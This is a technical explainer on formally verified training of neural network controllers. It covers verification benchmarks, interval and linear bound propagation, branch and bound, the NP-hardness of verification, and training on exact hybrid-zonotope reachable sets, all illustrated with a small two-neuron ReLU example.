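# Scaling formally verified training of neural networks to safety-critical control systems

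## What it means to train a network with a proof of safety

Verified training is any procedure that adjusts a neural network's weights until there is a mathematical proof that the network meets a stated requirement on every input in a stated set. Ordinary training instead lowers the average error over examples and ends when that error looks good enough. The difference matters most for controllers, which are networks that read a machine's state (its position, speed, and angles) many times a second and choose a force or steering command each time. The proof for a controller has to cover the network and the machine together. So far, researchers have completed such proofs only for small networks controlling machines whose state takes a dozen or so numbers to describe.

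*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes twelve test problems from a yearly competition between programs that check neural controllers. One is a pendulum, a ball on a rigid rod with a motor at the pivot. Every 0.05 seconds, a network reads the pendulum's angle from upright and its angular velocity, then sets the motor's torque. The pendulum can start at any angle between 1.0 and 1.175 radians and any velocity between 0 and 0.2. Between 0.5 and 1 second after the start, the angle must stay between 0 and 1 radians. This must hold for all of the infinitely many possible starting states.

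Another problem in the set applies the same kind of requirement to a car following another. A network with five layers of 20 neurons controls the following car's acceleration. The lead car, 79 to 100 metres ahead, suddenly brakes. For the next five seconds, the gap must never drop below 10 metres plus the distance the following car covers in 1.4 seconds.

### Why good test results do not settle it

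The obvious way to test a controller is to simulate it. *Neural-NPV Control* (2026) simulated a quadrotor (a four-rotor drone) from a million randomly drawn starting states, and the drone reached its target every time. The paper calls this "strong empirical support", which is about right. A million independent successes give 95% confidence that fewer than about three in a million starting states lead to failure, but they don't show where any failures might be.

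Random tests can also easily miss small failing regions. The competition's quadrotor problem leaves six of the drone's twelve state variables uncertain at the start. Suppose the controller fails in a region one tenth as wide as the box of possible starting states in each of those six directions. That region fills one millionth of the box, and a million random tests would miss it about 37% of the time. Starting states in service are not random draws either, so a drone whose daily route passes through the region would encounter the failure every day.

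Searching deliberately for failures works better than sampling at random, but failing to find one does not prove that a network is safe. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes a set of problems in which every requirement is false, and some of the violating inputs are placed where standard gradient-based attacks have trouble finding them. One entrant, SobolBox, infers safety from well-spread samples and a local search. On the main track, the organisers counted 55 of its results as wrong or as lacking a valid counterexample. The winning program, which computes proofs, had no such results.

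### The terms, on a network of two neurons

Most of the networks in this field are ReLU networks. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each entry and replaces negative results with zero; the last layer skips the replacement. Here is one with two neurons, a single input $x$ and a single output $u$:

$$u = \max(x, 0) - \max(x - 1, 0)$$

A specification formally states a set of inputs and what must hold for all of them, for example "for every $x$ between 0 and 2, $u$ is at most 1.5". The reachable set is everything the network can output from those inputs. In this case, algebra shows that the reachable set is the interval from 0 to 1, so the specification is true.

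The algebra often takes too much computation for a verifier, the program that looks for the proof. Suppose the verifier instead bounds each neuron separately. The first lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so their difference lies between −1 and 2. That interval is an over-approximation, meaning it contains the true reachable set and many values outside it. The extra values appear because the calculation ignores that both neurons depend on the same $x$. Since 2 exceeds the limit of 1.5, the proof fails even though the network is safe.

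A sound verifier never declares a false specification proved. The interval method is sound because its bounds always contain the true output, but here it can only return "unknown". A complete verifier, given enough time, either proves or disproves any specification. For this network, splitting the input range at 1 and 1.5 and bounding the three pieces separately gives upper bounds of at most 1.5, which proves the specification. Completeness usually requires bounding more pieces in this way, which takes more time.

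Control adds the plant, which is the physical system or the equations that model it. Controller and plant together, each acting on the other over time, form the closed loop:

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t), \qquad u_t = \pi_\theta(x_t)$$

where $x_t$ is the state at step $t$, $f$ is the plant and $\pi_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$. Fink, Adiego and colleagues, in *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, give a plain example of a closed-loop requirement: the temperature must never go above 60°C. No inspection of the network alone can establish that, because the temperature depends on what the plant does with a whole sequence of commands. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, use a car approaching an obstacle. The car may be in a perfectly safe position and already going too fast for any braking to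 help. The mistake happened several steps earlier.

Programs commonly verify a closed loop by pushing the whole start box through the network, then the plant, then the network again, enclosing the result in a slightly larger set each time. The excess from each step becomes part of the starting set for the next. In the competition's spacecraft-docking problem, simulated runs look stable, but the set that the verifier CORA computes grows uncontrollably, and CORA reports "unknown". Kresse and colleagues stress that the lack of a proof does not mean a controller is unsafe. A better program cannot always settle the question, because no algorithm can decide every question of what is reachable for sufficiently general hybrid systems, which mix continuous motion with discrete switches.

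Two further ideas, forward invariance and certificates, let a proof avoid following the system step by step. A set is forward invariant if a system that starts in it never leaves. If every state in the set leads to a state in the set one step later, the set is forward invariant, because the same argument applies at every later step. A certificate is a function of the state whose properties, once proved, imply that the closed loop is safe or stable. For example, if a controller halves the deviation $x$ from its target at every step, the function $V(x) = x^2$ drops to a quarter of its value each time. Proving that drop for every state proves that the system settles.

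### From penalties to proofs

Much work on safe neural control does not prove safety, and the labels do not always make this clear. The easiest method is to add a penalty to the training objective whenever a sampled state leads to a violation. *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) trains a controller this way and states that the result carries no formal guarantee, so it verifies the controller separately.

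Verifying a network after training gives a guarantee if it succeeds, but if it fails, the engineer gets a "no" or an "unknown" and little idea of what to change. *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis* (Chung and Kousik, 2025) describes the resulting process as training by trial and error. How a network is trained also affects how hard it is to verify. In one competition problem, a robot must drive around an obstacle to a goal, and the organisers supply two controllers of the same size, one trained with standard reinforcement learning and one trained on whole sets of states instead of single points. CORA proved both safe, taking 411.6 seconds for the standard controller and 2.3 seconds for the set-trained one.

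Repair starts from a controller that failed its check and changes as little of it as possible. Retraining can alter behaviour everywhere and introduce new failures. Kresse and colleagues repair controllers that divide the state space into finitely many cells and assign one action to each. Their procedure traces a failure back to the step where a different action would still have helped, and changes the action only in selected cells. They prove that the procedure terminates, though it may return "unknown".

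In verified training, the outcome of the check drives the change in the weights. The methods differ a great deal in detail but share one loop:

1. Propose weights, usually from ordinary training on the task.
2. Attempt the proof. If it fails, compute a number that measures by how much.
3. Change the weights in the direction that reduces that number.
4. Go back to step 2, and stop when the proof succeeds.

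The choice of number in step 2 does most of the work. Let $g_\theta(x)$ be the size of the violation that starts from $x$, positive when the specification breaks and zero or negative when it holds. For any samples $x_i$ from the input set $X$,

$$\max_i g_\theta(x_i) \;\le\; \max_{x \in X} g_\theta(x) \;\le\; \bar g(\theta)$$

The left side is the worst violation found by testing, the middle is the true worst violation over $X$, and the right side, $\bar g$, is a certified bound, proved to be at least as large as the true worst violation. Penalties at sampled points push down the left side, but the middle can stay positive. Certified training minimises $\bar g$, and once $\bar g$ is zero or less, every input in $X$ is safe. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov, 2026) builds a loss of this kind, which certifies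 an entire region of states at once when it is no longer positive.

Chung and Kousik ran the full training loop on a small control system. The plant was a double integrator, which behaves like a frictionless cart with a position and a velocity. The controller had three hidden neurons, and they first trained it on a deliberately bad policy that could let the cart leave its safe set. Their loss measured the overlap between the set of next states and the forbidden region. Every five iterations, a mixed-integer linear program (an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers) checked exactly whether the overlap was empty. The overlap was empty after 625 iterations and 12.6 seconds, and the safe set had become forward invariant.

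Counterexample-guided training, a popular variant, does not use the bound. A verifier finds an input that breaks the specification, training corrects the network on that input, and the search begins again. Correcting some points can break others, so the loop may never end, which Chung and Kousik call a "whack-a-mole" problem. Measuring the whole set avoids this problem, but it does not guarantee that training will end either. In the cart example, too high a learning rate kept training from reaching a safe controller. A network that ignores its input and always outputs the same harmless value satisfies many specifications, but proving it safe is worthless, so the training objective must also include the original task.

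### Three meanings of scale

A method that "scales" can be one that handles more neurons in the network, more variables in the plant's state, or a longer period of time covered by the proof. Progress on one of these doesn't necessarily carry over to another. The following results are CORA's on four finished controllers in the competition that Sasaki and colleagues report.

| Problem | Hidden neurons | State variables | Time covered | Result |
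|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 100 | 6 | 5 s | proved in 3.2 s |
| Unicycle-model car | 500 | 4 | 10 s | proved in 8.0 s |
| Quadrotor | 192 | 12 | 5 s | proved in 33.4 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 512 | 4 | 40 s | unknown after 95.0 s |

The docking controller is the one CORA fails to verify, although it is barely larger than the car's controller and its plant has as few variables as any in the table. It also has the longest time to cover and a wide start box, 36 metres across in each direction. The size of the start box can affect whether CORA succeeds. CORA proved another problem, a pole balanced on a cart, only after the start box was shrunk to 40% of its width in each of four dimensions, which leaves about 2.6% of the original volume.

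Training results also need to be compared with care. Chung and Kousik trained networks of up to 240 neurons with their method, but that experiment had two inputs, two outputs and no plant. Their cart experiment, whose proof covers all later steps, used a network of three neurons and had two state variables. The network size in one experiment therefore tells us little about the other. Covering unlimited time is also a separate achievement from handling many variables. For a quadrotor with ten state variables, Harapanahalli and colleagues certified a region in which neighbouring trajectories move closer together, but their condition does not require the region to be forward invariant, so the guarantee applies only while the drone stays inside.

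### Around a data point, or over a whole region

The largest networks with safety certificates are image classifiers, and their certificates concern local robustness, which means that the classifier's answer stays the same within a small distance of a given input. A classifier $F$ is locally robust at $x$ with radius $\varepsilon$ if $F(x') = F(x)$ for every $x'$ with $\|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon$. According to Fink and colleagues, most algorithms that verify networks in isolation check only properties of this form. The usual score, certified robust accuracy, is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which it also has a certificate at the chosen radius. These certificates do not cover images that lie outside the chosen radius of every test image.

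This may be tolerable for a classifier. As Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a suitably designed network can produce a certificate for each new picture in a single forward pass. If the certificate is too weak, the system can decline to answer. A controller often cannot decline, because by the time it reaches a state without a guarantee, the car may already be going too fast to stop. Local robustness also means only that nearby inputs get the same answer, so a locally robust controller can still give the same wrong command throughout a neighbourhood.

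A safety proof for a controller has to hold over a whole operating region, fixed before the machine starts. Kaulen and colleagues include problems about individual inputs and problems about whole regions in one competition. An image benchmark covers perturbations of individual pictures for a network with 138 million parameters. A benchmark of safety certificates for control systems requires properties to hold everywhere in a bounded state space, but its networks have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and its plants have two to six state variables.

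The gap has since widened. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) certifies the local robustness of image classifiers with one to two billion parameters. The quadrotor controller in the table has about 9,300, which makes it at least 100,000 times smaller. The number of inputs does not explain the gap, at least not in any simple way, because an image in the 138-million-parameter benchmark has 150,528 input values and the quadrotor has only twelve.

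## Why checking a network becomes expensive as it grows

Running a ReLU network on one input takes a few matrix multiplications. Proving something about every input in a set can take vastly longer, because each neuron can behave in two ways and the proof has to cover every combination that can occur. A tiny network is enough to show where the time goes. It is the two-neuron network from the previous section with its input shifted by one:

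$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x+1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x), \qquad -1 \le x \le 1$$

Here $\mathrm{ReLU}(a)$ means $\max(a, 0)$. Neuron A's input is $x+1$, which is never negative on this range, so A outputs it unchanged. Neuron B's input is $x$, which can have either sign, so B is undecided (researchers usually say "unstable"). When $x$ is negative, B outputs zero and $f = x+1$. When $x$ is positive, $f = (x+1) - x = 1$. The true range of $f$ is therefore $[0,1]$, so the specifications "$f$ is at least 0" and "$f$ is at most 1" both hold, with no margin.

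### Two cases per neuron

One undecided neuron gave two linear pieces, and $n$ undecided neurons can give up to $2^n$. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes the direct approach, which is to fix every ReLU as on or off, solve the resulting linear problem, and repeat for every combination. The paper's test case was ACAS Xu, a family of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons, which gives $2^{300}$, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$, combinations.

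Usually far fewer combinations can occur. Widening the example's input range to $[-2, 1]$ leaves both neurons undecided, which would allow four combinations. But B can only be on when $x > 0$, and A can only be off when $x < -1$, so "A off, B on" never happens and there are only three pieces. A single layer of $n$ neurons with $d$ inputs divides the input space into at most $\sum_{i=0}^{d} \binom{n}{i}$ pieces. For 300 neurons and five inputs, that is about 20 billion, far fewer than $2^{300}$. Later layers can divide each piece again.

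The algorithm in *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) first solves the linear part of the problem without the ReLU constraints. It splits a neuron into cases only when it can't repair the solution any other way. This let it handle networks about ten times larger than earlier tools could.

### One neuron as a mixed-integer program

A mixed-integer linear program can hold both cases of a neuron at once and leave the choice to a solver. Write $a$ for the neuron's input and $y$ for its output. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, give this encoding:

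$$y - s = a, \quad y \ge 0, \quad s \ge 0, \quad y \le M^{+}(1 - z), \quad s \le M^{-} z, \quad z \in \{0, 1\}$$

The variable $s$ holds the negative part that the ReLU discards, and the constants $M^{+}$ and $M^{-}$ must satisfy $-M^{-} \le a \le M^{+}$. If $z = 0$, then $s$ is zero and $y = a$, so the neuron is on. If $z = 1$, then $y$ is zero and the neuron is off. Constraints like these describe the whole network, and further constraints describe the input set and a violation of the specification. Any solution to all of them is a counterexample. If the solver proves that none exists, the specification holds.

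The constants matter a great deal. Solvers typically begin by letting $z$ take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program that they can solve quickly. Eliminating $z$ and $s$ then gives

$$y \le \frac{M^{+}(a + M^{-})}{M^{+} + M^{-}}$$

For neuron B the tightest constants are both 1, and the limit on $y$ is $(x+1)/2$. With constants of 100, the limit is $50 + x/2$, which is useless for an output that never exceeds 1. So even an exact method needs good bounds on every neuron before it starts. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, uses mixed-integer programs only on smaller networks and supplies them with bounds it has already computed.

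### What the hardness results say

Katz and colleagues also argued that the problem is NP-complete. This means that a violating input is easy to check once found, but no known method always finds one quickly, and such a method would also quickly solve thousands of other hard problems. Sälzer and Lange found gaps in the proof and repaired them. The original proof relied on guessing a violating input, without showing that it could be written in a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead guess which neurons are on. Once that pattern is fixed, a linear program can find a violating input if one exists, and solvable linear programs with rational coefficients have solutions of manageable length.

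The other half of the proof turns logic puzzles into networks. The puzzles ask whether some choice of true and false satisfies a long list of conditions, each of the form "this or this or that". With 1 for true and 0 for false, one ReLU neuron can evaluate one condition:

$$\mathrm{or}(x_1, x_2, x_3) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2 - x_3)$$

This equals 1 if any of the three inputs is 1, and 0 if all are 0. Further neurons rule out inputs between 0 and 1, so the puzzle has a solution exactly when all the conditions can reach 1 together. Sälzer and Lange show that verification stays hard in general even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output. It also stays hard when the weights and biases may take only three values: one negative, zero and one positive.

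A particular network may still be practical to check. The constructed networks have one input for every variable in the puzzle, while a controller may have four or six inputs. Sälzer and Lange also prove that the problem takes only polynomial time if the number of ReLU neurons has a fixed limit, so the difficulty comes from the number of neurons that can switch rather than the number of weights itself. Even networks built from logic puzzles can be manageable at moderate size. The 2026 competition included 100 of them, each with up to 100 variables and a time limit of about 100 seconds. Ladner and colleagues report that four verifiers solved all 100, while nnenum solved 31.

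Two networks that compute the same function can differ in how hard they are to verify. A program called ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that its outputs stay the same but more of its neurons are undecided, which makes the same specification harder to prove.

NP-completeness also matters for safety because it can be easier to confirm that a network is unsafe than that it is safe. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on that single input, but a proof that no counterexample exists may have to cover an enormous number of cases, and there may be no short proof.

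### Intervals

The cheapest way to avoid cases is the interval method from the previous section, known as interval propagation. It stores a box as a centre $m$ and a radius $r$ in each coordinate. A layer that computes $Wx + b$ turns it into

$$\text{centre } Wm + b, \qquad \text{radius } |W|\,r$$

where $|W|$ is the matrix of absolute values. The ReLU then acts on both ends of each interval. In the example, A lies in $[0,2]$ and B in $[0,1]$, as before the shift. The output $A - B$ has centre $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$ and radius $1 + 0.5 = 1.5$, which gives $[-1, 2]$ again and proves neither specification.

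All this takes about as much computation as running the network twice. But $|W|$ discards the signs that would have let errors cancel, and the resulting looseness compounds with depth. If a layer rotates its two inputs by 45 degrees, the true set only turns, but the radius of the box around it grows by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$. After ten such layers, the box is 32 times too wide in each direction.

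### Lines

Linear relaxation keeps track of how each neuron depends on the input. CROWN, a method from 2018, encloses each undecided neuron between two straight lines. If its input $a$ lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, then

$$\alpha a \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(a) \;\le\; \frac{u(a - l)}{u - l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

The upper line is the same as in the relaxed integer program. Decided neurons are already linear and need no approximation. To bound the output from above, the method works backwards from the output, replacing each neuron by its upper line where its coefficient is positive and by its lower line where it is negative. This leaves a linear function of the input, $c \cdot x + d$, whose maximum over a box is $c \cdot m + |c| \cdot r + d$.

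In the example A is exact and B has a negative coefficient, so the upper bound uses B's lower line:

$$f(x) \le (x+1) - \alpha x = 1 + (1-\alpha)x$$

The maximum is 2 with $\alpha = 0$, which is no better than intervals, and 1 with $\alpha = 1$, which is exact. The lower bound is $(x+1) - (x+1)/2 = (x+1)/2$, which is never negative. One pass proves both specifications if it uses the right slope. The α-CROWN refinement searches for good slopes by gradient ascent.

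On the wider range $[-2,1]$ the method gives looser bounds, because both neurons are now undecided. A lies below $2(x+2)/3$ and B lies above $\alpha x$. The best choice, $\alpha = 2/3$, gives an upper bound of $4/3$ on $f$, and the best lower bound is $-1/3$. Since $f$ itself still stays between 0 and 1, the entire excess comes from approximating two neurons at once.

Lines also take more computation than intervals. CROWN gets the numbers $l$ and $u$ for each neuron by running the same backward pass from that neuron. For a network of $L$ layers with $n$ neurons each, this takes about $L^2 n^3 / 2$ multiplications for each direction of bound, compared with $L n^2$ for an ordinary run, a ratio of $Ln/2$. For six layers of 50 neurons, the size of an ACAS Xu network, one set of bounds takes about as much computation as 150 ordinary runs. For ten layers of 1,000 neurons, it takes about as much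 as 5,000. Graphics processors do much of this work in parallel, which is a large part of why the method is practical.

### Branch and bound

When the bounds aren't tight enough, a verifier can split the problem in two, bound each part, and keep splitting the parts it has not proved. It stops when it has proved every part or found a real violation.

The simplest thing to split is the input range. We can cut $[-1,1]$ at zero and use intervals again on each half. On the left, A lies in $[0,1]$ and B is 0, so $f$ lies in $[0,1]$. On the right, A lies in $[1,2]$ and B in $[0,1]$, so $f$ lies in $[0,2]$. Together, these bounds prove that $f$ is at least 0, but not that it is at most 1.

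Further cuts tighten the interval bound slowly. To the right of zero, a piece of width $w$ gets an upper bound of $1 + w$, because intervals still treat A and B as unrelated. No finite number of cuts therefore proves $f \le 1$. Proving the slightly weaker $f \le 1.01$ takes 100 pieces on the right half, and a problem that needed 100 pieces along each of six inputs would have a trillion boxes. Linear propagation is exact on each half after a single cut, because B is then decided and $f$ is $x+1$ on the left and 1 on the right. A bound that takes more computation per box can easily save more than it adds by reducing the number of splits.

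The verifier can also split a neuron into two cases, one where its input is at least zero and one where it is at most zero. On the range $[-2,1]$, splitting B alone is enough. With B off, $f$ equals A, and the lines give $[0,1]$. With B on, A is also on and $f = 1$. In a large network, the boundary between a neuron's two cases can run diagonally through the input space. Boxes can't match such a boundary exactly, so the verifier has to add the assumption as a constraint. The β in α,β-CROWN refers to a way of doing this inside the bound calculation. Once every undecided neuron has been split, each remaining case is linear and a linear program can settle it exactly, which makes the method complete. In the worst case, splitting $n$ undecided neurons produces $2^n$ cases.

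The better kind of split depends on the problem. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, splits inputs for small problems and neurons for larger ReLU networks.

### What verifiers manage now

VNN-COMP, the yearly competition for neural network verifiers, runs every verifier on cloud machines of equal cost. Each problem consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. The 2025 competition had 16 regular and 9 extended sets of problems, and α,β-CROWN won with 2,575 regular problems solved (Kaulen et al.). The 2026 competition had 24 regular and 6 extended sets. α,β-CROWN won again, solving 3,164 of the 3,373 regular problems (94%) and all 245 extended ones. It proved the specification in 1,982 of the regular problems and found a counterexample in 1,182. Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude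 Code, came second with 3,108 solved.

The table gives α,β-CROWN's 2026 results on some of these sets. Most of the time limits are averages.

| Problem set | Parameters | Inputs | What one proof covers | Time limit | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone stability | 275 | 6 | a ring of states around the target | 30 s | 80 of 80 |
| Safety certificates for control | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | the whole bounded state space | 90 s | 12 of 12 |
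| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | a range of aircraft states | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | small changes to one image | 100 s | 123 of 200 |
| Indoor camera images | 466,000–7.4 million | 5,376 | a tiny camera movement | 210 s | 99 of 100 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | small changes to one image | 100 s | 160 of 200 |
| VGGNet16 images | 138 million | 150,528 | changes to some or all pixels of one image | 20 min | 18 of 18 |

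Parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty here. The vision transformers are almost 2,000 times smaller than VGGNet16, yet α,β-CROWN solved only 62% of their problems, partly because the transformer and CIFAR-100 benchmarks exclude problems that a basic CROWN pass could already prove. The ACAS Xu row is better evidence of progress, because the networks and properties have stayed the same since 2017. Verification times that year ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. Three verifiers now solve each of the 186 problems within two minutes.

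The results of SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entrant, show how much verification depends on splitting. SuperSimple searches for counterexamples by gradient descent, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and stops without splitting if those fail. It found 1,007 counterexamples to the winner's 1,182, but only 544 proofs to the winner's 1,982. On the safety certificates for control, it found all six counterexamples but none of the six proofs.

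Widening a network can also make it slower to check. In the original evaluation of one set of networks trained specifically for certification, α,β-CROWN checked 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. At a small perturbation radius, 6.6% of the checks timed out for a seven-layer CIFAR-10 classifier and 14.3% for a wider version of it. Certified accuracy fell from 66.0% to 60.3%, but this doesn't show that the wider network is less robust. If every timed-out image were in fact safe, the figures would be about 72.6% for the original network and 74.6% for the wider one. At a radius four times larger, the extra width made almost no difference to the time-outs.

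Reported proofs are also not always reliable. In 2025 the verifier NNV reported proofs for 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 problems, while α,β-CROWN reported counterexamples for 29, so the two tools contradict each other on at least 19 problems. NNV includes a method for larger networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which probably explains the conflict. Rounding is another problem, because many proofs assume exact arithmetic while the network runs in floating point. In 2026 the organisers counted one of α,β-CROWN's answers as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. They hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

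### A small region and an operating region

A controller with a few thousand parameters is not trivial to verify, although the bottom row of the table might suggest it is. The computation a proof needs depends on how many neurons are undecided over the region it covers, and a small region leaves most of them decided. In the example, when inputs are between 0.4 and 0.6, both neurons are always on, so $f$ is exactly 1 and there is nothing to split.

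Suppose a large network has 10,000 neurons whose inputs, at the centre of the region, are spread evenly between −1 and 1. If moving around the region changes each input by at most 0.001, about 10 neurons are undecided, which allows at most 1,024 combinations. If moving around a larger region changes each input by up to 0.5, about 5,000 neurons are undecided, and the limit rises to about $10^{1505}$. Real networks are less regular, and most of the combinations never occur. But a successful proof over the smaller region gives very little reason to expect one over the larger one.

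PyRAT's results suggest that a network's size alone doesn't determine how hard it is to verify. PyRAT proved 15 of the 18 VGGNet16 properties. In the drone stability set, whose network is 500,000 times smaller, it proved none of the 68 properties that α,β-CROWN proved. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the drone problems had much shorter time limits.

Many small proofs can in principle cover an operating region, and this sometimes works for systems with few variables. In the indoor camera problems, however, each proof covers camera movements of only around a hundredth of a millimetre, or rotations of around 0.00025 degrees. Covering one metre of travel along a single axis would take about 50,000 such regions. Allowing ten degrees of rotation as well would multiply that by about 20,000, to a billion regions. At one second each, these would take more than 30 years of computing for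 one scene.

Local robustness also can't serve as the specification for a whole operating region. A classifier that is locally robust at every point of a connected region must give the same answer throughout it, because the answer can't change near any point. Someone has to specify which outputs are acceptable in each part of the region instead. Even then, as Sasaki and colleagues point out, VNN-COMP focuses on the network, not the closed loop.

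### What training adds

These figures are all for checking a finished network once. During training the weights keep changing, and a proof about the old weights generally doesn't carry over to the new ones. Chung and Kousik's three-neuron cart controller, described earlier, already needed about 125 exact checks. The six image classifiers trained for certification needed 60,000 checks after training, and the 2,994 that timed out would alone take about 35 days of computing if run one after another. Checking each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images once in each of 100 passes would require five million checks, which would take about 58 days at one second each.

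The check also has to supply a gradient, meaning how the result would change if each weight changed slightly. A bare "yes" or "no" can't do that, because a slight change in the weights usually leaves the answer the same. A bound can, and certified training builds its losses from bounds for this reason, but some bounds are much more informative than others. Give neuron B an adjustable weight $w$:

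$$f_w(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x+1) - w\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x), \qquad -1 \le x \le 1$$

At $w = 0.5$ the true maximum is 1.5, so the specification $f \le 1$ fails, and raising $w$ to 1 would fix it. The linear upper bound with $\alpha = 1$ is $2 - w$. Its derivative is −1, so training on this bound would raise $w$. The interval upper bound is 2 for every $w \ge 0$, so its derivative with respect to $w$ is zero. Training on the interval bound would leave $w$ unchanged and reduce the output of A instead, which would change the network's behavior even for negative inputs, where it already met the specification.

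## Training on the exact set of outputs

The interval bound gave a useless gradient because it described the network's outputs too loosely. One remedy is to describe them exactly and train on that description. Chung and Kousik, whose three-neuron cart controller appeared earlier, do this with a kind of set called a hybrid zonotope. The exact check is NP-hard in general, but it took only about 0.3 seconds in their largest experiment, which used 240 neurons. Computing the gradient took nearly all of the training time in that experiment.

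### Hybrid zonotopes

A zonotope has a centre point and a few fixed vectors, called generators. It contains every point you can reach by multiplying each generator by a coefficient between −1 and 1 and adding the results to the centre. Two perpendicular generators give a rectangle, and a third, slanted one turns it into a hexagon. Adding linear equations that the coefficients must satisfy gives a constrained zonotope, which can represent any bounded convex shape with flat faces.

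A hybrid zonotope also has binary generators, whose coefficients must be exactly −1 or 1:

$$Z = \{\, c + G^c \xi^c + G^b \xi^b \;:\; \|\xi^c\|_\infty \le 1,\;\; \xi^b \in \{-1,1\}^{n_b},\;\; A^c \xi^c + A^b \xi^b = b \,\}$$

Here $c$ is the centre, the columns of $G^c$ and $G^b$ are the continuous and binary generators, and $A^c$, $A^b$ and $b$ define the equality constraints. Each choice of the binary coefficients gives one convex, possibly empty piece, so a set with $n_b$ binary generators can have up to $2^{n_b}$ pieces. The pieces don't have to touch, so the set can have holes and gaps.

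Passing such a set through a layer's $Wx + b$ is easy: multiply the centre and the generators by $W$ and add the constants to the centre. The ReLU takes more work. Suppose a neuron's input $v$ lies between $-a$ and $a$. As in the mixed-integer encoding, let $y$ be its output and $s$ the negative part that it discards, so that $v = y - s$. Then set

$$y = \tfrac{a}{2}(1 + \xi_1), \qquad s = \tfrac{a}{2}(1 + \xi_2), \qquad \xi_1 + \xi_3 = \beta - 1, \qquad \xi_2 + \xi_4 = -\beta - 1$$

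where $\beta$ is a binary coefficient and the four $\xi$ are continuous ones. If $\beta = -1$, the first equation holds only when $\xi_1$ and $\xi_3$ are both −1, so $y = 0$ and the neuron is off. If $\beta = 1$, the second equation forces $\xi_2 = -1$, so $s = 0$ and $y = v$. The coefficients $\xi_3$ and $\xi_4$ only take up slack.

One neuron therefore needs four continuous generators, one binary generator and two constraints, plus a third constraint that sets $v$ equal to the value arriving from the previous layer. *Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) proves that a hybrid zonotope with $4n$ continuous generators, $n$ binary generators and $3n$ constraints exactly represents a network with $n$ ReLU neurons. A network with 240 neurons needs 960 continuous generators, 240 binary generators and 720 constraints, which fit easily in memory even though they can describe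 up to $2^{240}$ pieces. It is still hard to check properties of the set, such as whether any of it lies in a forbidden region.

### Measuring how far apart two sets are

The forbidden region can be a hybrid zonotope too. Its intersection with the output set is then another hybrid zonotope, defined by the constraints of both sets and an equation that sets a point in one equal to a point in the other. Solving a mixed-integer linear program determines whether the intersection is empty.

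A test that returns only "empty" or "not empty" provides no gradient for training, so Chung and Kousik add an adjustable scale $r$. The coefficients that describe the scaled set can range from $-r$ to $r$ instead of from −1 to 1, so the set grows with $r$ and has its true size at $r = 1$. The scaling factor $r^*$ is the smallest $r$ at which the outputs and the unsafe set share a point.

If the real sets overlap, they share a point at $r = 1$, so $r^*$ is at most 1. So if $r^*$ is greater than 1, the real sets do not overlap, and none of the infinitely many inputs leads to an unsafe output. The goal of training is therefore to raise $r^*$ above 1.

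The two-neuron network with the adjustable weight shows how this behaves:

$$f_w(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x+1) - w\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x), \qquad -2 \le x \le 1$$

Suppose outputs between 1.2 and 2.8 are unsafe, and scale that interval about its centre, 2. At $w = 0.5$ the largest output is 1.5. The unsafe interval just touches the outputs when it is shrunk to 0.625 of its width, so $r^* = 0.625$. For any $w$ between 0 and 1 the largest output is $2 - w$, which gives $r^* = 1.25w$. The network becomes safe once $w$ exceeds 0.8.

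### Where the gradient comes from

The mixed-integer program computes $r^*$ but doesn't supply a usable gradient. The standard way to differentiate the result of an optimisation is to calculate how each variable would change if the problem changed slightly, but a coefficient that must be −1 or 1 can't change by a small amount. Fixing the binary coefficients at the values the solver found would make the problem differentiable, but the gradient would describe only one piece of the output set, and computing it would require solving the full mixed-integer program at every training step.

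Chung and Kousik instead compute the gradient from a relaxed problem, in which the binary coefficients can take any value between −1 and 1. This leaves a linear program. Every solution of the original program also satisfies the relaxed one, so the relaxed answer, $r_{\mathrm{LP}}$, can't be larger than $r^*$. They train on the gradient of $r_{\mathrm{LP}}$ and periodically solve the mixed-integer program to check whether $r^*$ itself has passed 1. When it has, they have a proof and stop training.

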